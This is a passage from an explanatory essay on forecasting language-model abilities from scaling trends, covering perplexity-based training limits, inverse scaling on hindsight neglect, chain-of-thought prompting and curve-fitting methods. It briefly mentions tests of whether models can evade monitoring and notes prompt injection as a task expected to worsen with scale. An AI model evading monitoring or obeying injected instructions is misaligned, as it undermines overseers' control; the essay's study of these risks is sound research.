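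OpenAI published its own figures for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As perplexity fell, the models gained new abilities, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

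Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers might not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a similar remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI had the same problem in 2022, when it could forecast GPT-4's loss but could not use that forecast to predict the model's score on hindsight neglect.

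OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), but did not say where the first limit should be.

Anthropic's reply came from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after its text-prediction training, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. The main objection was that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of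 an index that Epoch AI developed:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a lower score than o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

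Kaplan's other two objections concern incentives. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thought developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also respond to a limit on text-prediction training by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considered more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

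Comparing models from different developers is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to any fixed limit. This matters less for a forecast within one model series, where the developer can use the same tokenizer and test data throughout.

Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". That is reasonable for an overall index but doesn't hold for every task. As models in the Prize's series grew, their loss improved while their accuracy on hindsight neglect fell from about 50% to well below it. A forecaster who treated the smaller models' accuracy as a minimum for the larger ones would have been wrong. The problem doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, since PaLM's models had none.

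Kaplan proposed tracking loss alongside an overall capability score, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The overall score would include gains from reinforcement learning, but it would still be an average over many benchmarks. If hindsight neglect were one of 50 equally weighted tests, a 30-point fall on it would lower the average by 0.6 points. Direct tests can detect a change in one behaviour, but only once there is a model to test.

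## Whether other methods could have forecast the reversal

There were other ways to anticipate GPT-4's score on hindsight neglect besides fitting curves to small models' scores. People can expect a trend to reverse without a formula for it, and a different prompt can bring out an ability that the standard test misses. Researchers have also proposed curves that can change direction, and ways to detect an ability in models that don't yet show it.

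### Who expected a turn

Two readers of *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the September 2022 post on the first-round winners, came close to anticipating the recovery. One was the commenter who suspected a reversal from the kink in the curves, and the next comment links to Wei and colleagues' PaLM paper from that November. The other thought larger models would answer by expected value more often, which was wrong for the models the Prize had tested but right for PaLM and GPT-4.

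Wei and colleagues also point to precedents in three BIG-bench tasks, including TruthfulQA, on which scores had already fallen and then risen with scale.

After the first PaLM results, a reader argued in an online discussion that most people can do all four of the first-round tasks, so larger models would eventually do them too. The reader offered even odds that scale alone would fix NeQA, the negated-question task, within two years, and four-to-one odds if ordinary tuning also counted. Ethan Perez, one of the Prize's organisers, was unsure, because a model might have the knowledge a task needs without the prompt bringing it out, and models would not necessarily come to behave like people.

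Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, was more confident. In a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the post on the second-round winners, Gwern thought it probable that several of the tasks on which performance was still declining were U-shaped, and that nobody had yet tested them on GPT-4 or other models able to solve them. GPT-4's good result on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered, later supported this, but its poor result on Memo Trap did not. The organisers expected performance on at least one kind of task, prompt injection, to keep getting worse, because training gives a model no way to tell its instructions apart from the text it is working on.

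Predicting that a trend will reverse is much easier than predicting when. None of these forecasts gave the amount of compute at which the reversal would happen. The closest any came was to name GPT-4, but by then PaLM's performance on hindsight neglect had already recovered and GPT-4 had finished training.

Even so, a vague expectation would have been more useful than a confident extrapolation. Suppose that in October 2022 a forecaster gave GPT-4 a 50% chance of scoring about 90% on hindsight neglect and a 50% chance of scoring about 10%. Reporting only the average, 50%, would be misleading, because the forecaster thinks that score very unlikely. A developer who saw both possibilities would know that the trend can't be trusted and the new model needs testing.

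### Asking models to reason first

The reader who had expected more expected-value answers also proposed an experiment: tell the model that it is a smart statistical assistant and have it think step by step. Wei and colleagues ran something similar on PaLM. They put one solved item in front of the question, wrote out the reasoning behind its answer, and let the model write its own reasoning before answering. This is chain-of-thought prompting. To isolate its effect, they also tested the same solved item without the reasoning:

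| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved item, immediate answer | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| Same item, reasoning first | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Difference in points | +0.9 | +42.5 | +29.5 | +10.4 |

With reasoning, the U-shaped curve disappears and accuracy rises with each increase in model size. Reasoning helps the 8-billion-parameter model most, but only raises its accuracy from 14.0% to 56.5%, which is roughly chance. In the two-rule formula, 14.0% means that the share of items on which the model follows the outcome rule is 72 percentage points higher than the share on which it follows the expected-value rule. At 56.5%, the expected-value share is 13 points higher. Writing out its reasoning stopped the model from favouring the wrong rule but didn't make it good at applying the right one. It may have tried the calculation and often got it wrong,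 or it may have been guessing. Reading its written reasoning would help to settle which.

The comparison is also slightly uneven. Wei and colleagues scored the reasoned answers by looking for an exact match in the model's text, so a reply that never gave Y or N counted as wrong, and a model that guessed could score below 50%.

The 62B model is a much better candidate for an early sign. It scored 44.8% on the standard prompt, which was hard to interpret on its own, and 90.8% when it reasoned before answering. A forecaster with both scores would have known that a model with a ninth of the largest model's compute could already judge most of these bets correctly, and might well have guessed that a larger model would do so without reasoning first.

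Smaller models would have given no such warning. A straight line through the 1B and 8B scores with reasoning prompts predicts about 58% for the largest model, which is far better than the 0% implied by the standard scores but still near chance. The largest models OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding scores were probably trained with less compute than PaLM 8B, so reasoning prompts would probably have revealed little about them either.

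There is a further problem with treating success under one prompt as a sign of later success under another. If the sign were reliable, it should work on the Prize's other tasks too:

| Task | 62B, reasoning first | 540B, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Resisting Correction (copy text without fixing it) | 99.3% | 82.7% |
| Memo Trap | 90.4% | 40.2% |
| NeQA | 69.3% | 40.0% |
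| Repetitive Algebra | 51.2% | 90.6% |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 14.2% | 59.9% |

Across the ten tasks that Wei and colleagues tested both ways, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.37. Memo Trap is the clearest false positive. The 62B model nearly always answered correctly when it reasoned first, but the largest PaLM model and GPT-4 both still scored below chance when they didn't. Sig Figs is the opposite case, since performance recovered even though the results with the reasoning prompt gave no sign that it would.

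Readers of the second-round post disagreed about what these gains mean. One reported that many of the Prize's failures disappear if the prompt includes "Let's think step by step", but gave no figures and didn't name the tasks. Gwern suggested that inverse scaling might be a kind of "hidden scaling", in which a bad prompt masks a growing ability, but pointed out that larger models had still given worse answers to the original prompt. Another reader wondered whether written reasoning supplies steps that the model can't carry out internally or makes it more likely to choose the right kind of reasoning. The first explanation leaves unclear why larger models did worse than small ones, and the second fits hindsight neglect better, at least for the 62B model.

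More recent work suggests that no single prompt brings out the most ability. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more, by 28 points on average. Hakim then told seven models to keep their answers short, for instance under 50 words on mathematics problems. The large models gained 26 points, and their deficit shrank from 44 points to 15. On grade-school mathematics, their 13-point deficit became an 8-point lead.

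Shorter answers helped on Hakim's problems, but Hakim did not test hindsight neglect, where longer answers helped PaLM. Some of Hakim's gain may also come from using only problems that large models had done badly on, since almost any change of prompt then had more room to help than to hurt. Even so, forecasters should try several prompts, because a low score under one is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

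### Curves that can bend

In October 2022, two months after GPT-4 finished training, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, published a formula that can represent a reversal. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a simple power law is a straight line. Their formula joins several nearly straight pieces at smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

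Here y is a score such as the error rate, and x is compute or some other measure of scale. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets the slope of the first piece. The last factor bends the curve at d, where c₁ sets how much the slope changes and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another factor with its own three constants. If c₀ is negative and c₁ is positive and larger in magnitude, the error first rises and then falls, as it did on hindsight neglect.

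Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four earlier ones, none of which can produce a curve that changes direction. Theirs gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the image-recognition tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runners-up. It also extrapolated double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and falls again with scale. Their examples of double descent come from translation models, and translation is very different from a test like hindsight neglect.

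Being able to draw a reversal is different from being able to predict one. PaLM's error rates correspond to a c₀ of about −0.08 before the turn and a c₁ of about 0.8. If we set f to 0.5, the last factor has these values:

| Compute, relative to the break | Last factor |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.99996 |
| 1/10 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.16 |

At a tenth of the compute where the curve breaks, the coming turn lowers an 80% error rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of such a score on 315 items is about 2.3 points, so a forecaster fitting the curve to models of that size couldn't tell whether a large turn, a small one or none was coming.

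Caballero and colleagues found the same limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The curve bends at around 415 training examples, but they needed results from at least 720 to extrapolate it accurately. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many training runs, they still needed results from 415 examples, where the bend occurs. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest model tested.

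The formula also needs a lot of data. A curve that starts flat, gets worse and then recovers has two breaks and up to nine constants, and the PaLM data has only four scores. Caballero and colleagues got good forecasts for some tasks from seven sizes of GPT-3, but results on many other tasks were so noisy that good forecasts would have needed considerably more sizes.

One response is to forecast a range instead of a single curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) does this and includes double descent among its tests, on the grounds that extrapolations of such curves are inherently uncertain. For hindsight neglect, a range that reflected the uncertainty of extrapolating from small models would have been very wide, so it would have allowed for GPT-4's score without predicting it.

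### Sorting questions by difficulty

A flat average can hide opposing trends among easy and hard questions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for such trends by testing 56 models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They divided the questions into ten groups by how much probability the weaker models gave to the correct answer.

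Performance on the hardest questions first worsened with scale and then improved, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score barely changed until both groups were improving, when it rose sharply.

One of the hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The weaker models tended to overlook the "doesn't" and gave the correct answer an average probability of 18%, less than they gave any of the other three answers. Missing the negation misleads models here as the outcome rule does in hindsight neglect.

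Wu and Lo developed a forecasting method that splits questions into easy, medium and hard groups. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models from before the sudden improvement, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the later rise in accuracy on MMLU, whereas a standard S-shaped curve did not.

The test was somewhat generous, because Wu and Lo picked the starting point of the rise by hand from the full results. A forecaster wouldn't know where that point was, or whether the available models came close enough to it. Hindsight neglect is not among the six tasks they mainly studied, and it would be poorly suited to sorting into easy and hard groups. Its bets share one template and one misleading pattern, so the whole dataset behaves like one of their hard groups, with no easy group for comparison.

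Their curve for hard questions is still worth trying, because it is a parabola, which can reverse direction once and needs only three scores to fit. When fitted to the accuracy of the three smaller PaLM models against the logarithm of compute, it predicts 93% for the largest model, which actually scored 88.3%.

The forecast's apparent success depends almost entirely on the 62B model, which was already past the point where accuracy began to rise again. If the model's score is replaced with the 29.0% that Wei and colleagues first reported by mistake, the forecast drops to 51%. Ordinary sampling error in the 62B score, about 2.8 points, is enough to move the forecast by 7 or 8 points.

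The same calculation gives mixed results on the Prize's other tasks:

| Task | Parabola's forecast for 540B | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | 93% | 88.3% |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | 45% | 44.1% |
| Resisting Correction | 88% | 82.7% |
| Into the Unknown | 13% | 36.7% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 48% | 90.6% |
| Sig Figs | 9% | 59.9% |

Of the ten tasks scored by accuracy, the parabola comes within 10 points on five and misses by more than 20 on the other five. Sig Figs shows why it misses, since scores on that task fell from 40.8% to 37.8% to 26.8% across the three smaller models, up to 62 billion parameters, and rose only in the largest model. A parabola can bend upward, but nothing in the three smaller models' scores indicated that it should.

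### Fine-tuning small models

If a small model can't do a task when prompted, a developer can train it further on solved examples and see how quickly it learns. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used this method to forecast when larger models would start to perform above chance without the extra training.

They worked with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. Almost all of them performed at or near chance when prompted. The researchers fine-tuned these copies on different numbers of solved examples, and found that the more examples they used, the weaker the copy that could rise above chance. They described the pattern with this formula:

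E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss a model has to reach before its score starts to rise. The other three letters are fitted constants. To predict when a model will succeed with prompting alone, the researchers set D to the small number of solved examples in the prompt.

Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and each predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. On MMLU and grade-school mathematics, the method worked with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared. On the other two benchmarks, it needed about half. They acknowledge that this falls far short of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast, though OpenAI was predicting an ability that its small models already had.

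They did not test hindsight neglect. PaLM's accuracy first rose above chance between 290 and 2,530 zettaFLOP, so forecasting the rise at a quarter of that compute would have required a model trained with roughly 70 to 630 zettaFLOP. If GPT-4's series turned at a similar point, such a model would have needed about 3 to 30 times the compute of the largest models OpenAI probably used for its coding forecast. Such runs would have been expensive but would have cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did.

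The fine-tuning examples would need to be chosen carefully, because a model trained on the Prize's own items could get a perfect score by reversing the outcome rule, answering N whenever the player won and Y whenever the player lost. The examples would have to include wins and losses for both good and bad bets. They should also include bets where the odds and the amounts favour different answers.

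The formula would need changing too, because Snell and colleagues assume that performance stays flat and then rises, while accuracy on hindsight neglect falls well below chance before it rises. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one that is already there. The difference matters for this task because a model might quickly learn to value bets during fine-tuning and still follow the outcome rule when it sees the original prompt.

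### How well researchers can predict task scores now

Later evidence suggests that performance on many tasks, as on hindsight neglect, does not improve predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the expected relationship with loss. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

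Small changes to a test can affect how performance on it changes with scale. Lourie and colleagues found that performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction with scale in one project but improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A trend seen in one version of hindsight neglect may therefore not hold in a reworded version.

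The 39% figure measures how often one kind of formula fits data from a single project, so it doesn't show that the other 61% of tasks are unpredictable. But the researchers agree with Caballero and colleagues that results from before the turn in a U-shaped task can't be used to predict what comes after it.

Other recent studies did better, on tasks where larger models reliably improve:

- Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, predicted scores from training compute and prompt length together. They fitted their formula to versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which used about five times as much compute as the larger of the two, the errors on arithmetic, common sense and translation were all about 3 points or less. On a small model from another developer, the common-sense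 forecast was off by 26 points.
- Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried a close relative of OpenAI's coding formula on mathematics problems, using the Pythia models. The forecasts were reliable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI's coding forecast reached ten times further.

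Montgomery and colleagues' formula would fail on hindsight neglect because it assumes that scores rise with compute and, as long as the prompt fits within the model's limit, with the number of solved examples. Models go wrong on this task because of the ten solved bets in the prompt.

The study of mathematics problems contains a more promising idea. To predict how often a model would solve a problem, the researchers used a formula that included both compute and the probability the model gives to a correct written solution. The formula's constants stayed stable even when they fitted it to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, although the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

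A forecaster could adapt this to hindsight neglect by writing out the expected-value calculation for each bet and measuring the probability a model assigns to it. That probability might rise steadily in small models while their Y or N answers stayed at chance or got worse. This would measure the ability to value bets separately, which the Prize's accuracy score can't do. It still wouldn't show when a model would start using that ability to answer immediately, and nobody appears to have tried this approach.

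Forecasters could also predict scores from loss instead of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This makes it easier to combine results from different models into one curve. But GPT-4 had a lower loss than any of the small models trained alongside it, so a forecaster would still have to extend the curve into a range with no scores. The paper also notes that better metrics reduce irregular trends but don't eliminate them.

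### Registering forecasts in advance

Researchers have tested most of these methods on results that already existed, which makes it easy to choose a favourable starting point or curve. Registering predictions before large training runs, as OpenAI planned in 2023 to do for a range of capabilities, would be a stricter test. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist could still say only at what loss to expect new abilities, but not which abilities they would be.

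The hindsight-neglect task became public too late for such a register. For tasks that already exist, a useful entry would specify the prompt and whether the model may reason before answering, since reasoning first made a large difference to PaLM 62B's performance. It would also give probabilities for different outcomes, including a reversal of the trend.

Developers could also register forecasts about groups of tasks. Between PaLM's two largest models, accuracy rose by at least 6 points on seven of the Prize's ten accuracy-scored tasks, barely changed on two and fell on one. Someone who knew only this might give the next declining task about a 70% chance of improving with a similar increase in scale. That estimate rests on one model series and a contest that deliberately collected unusual tasks, and it doesn't identify which tasks will improve. But it would have predicted GPT-4's result better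 than extending each decline in a straight line.
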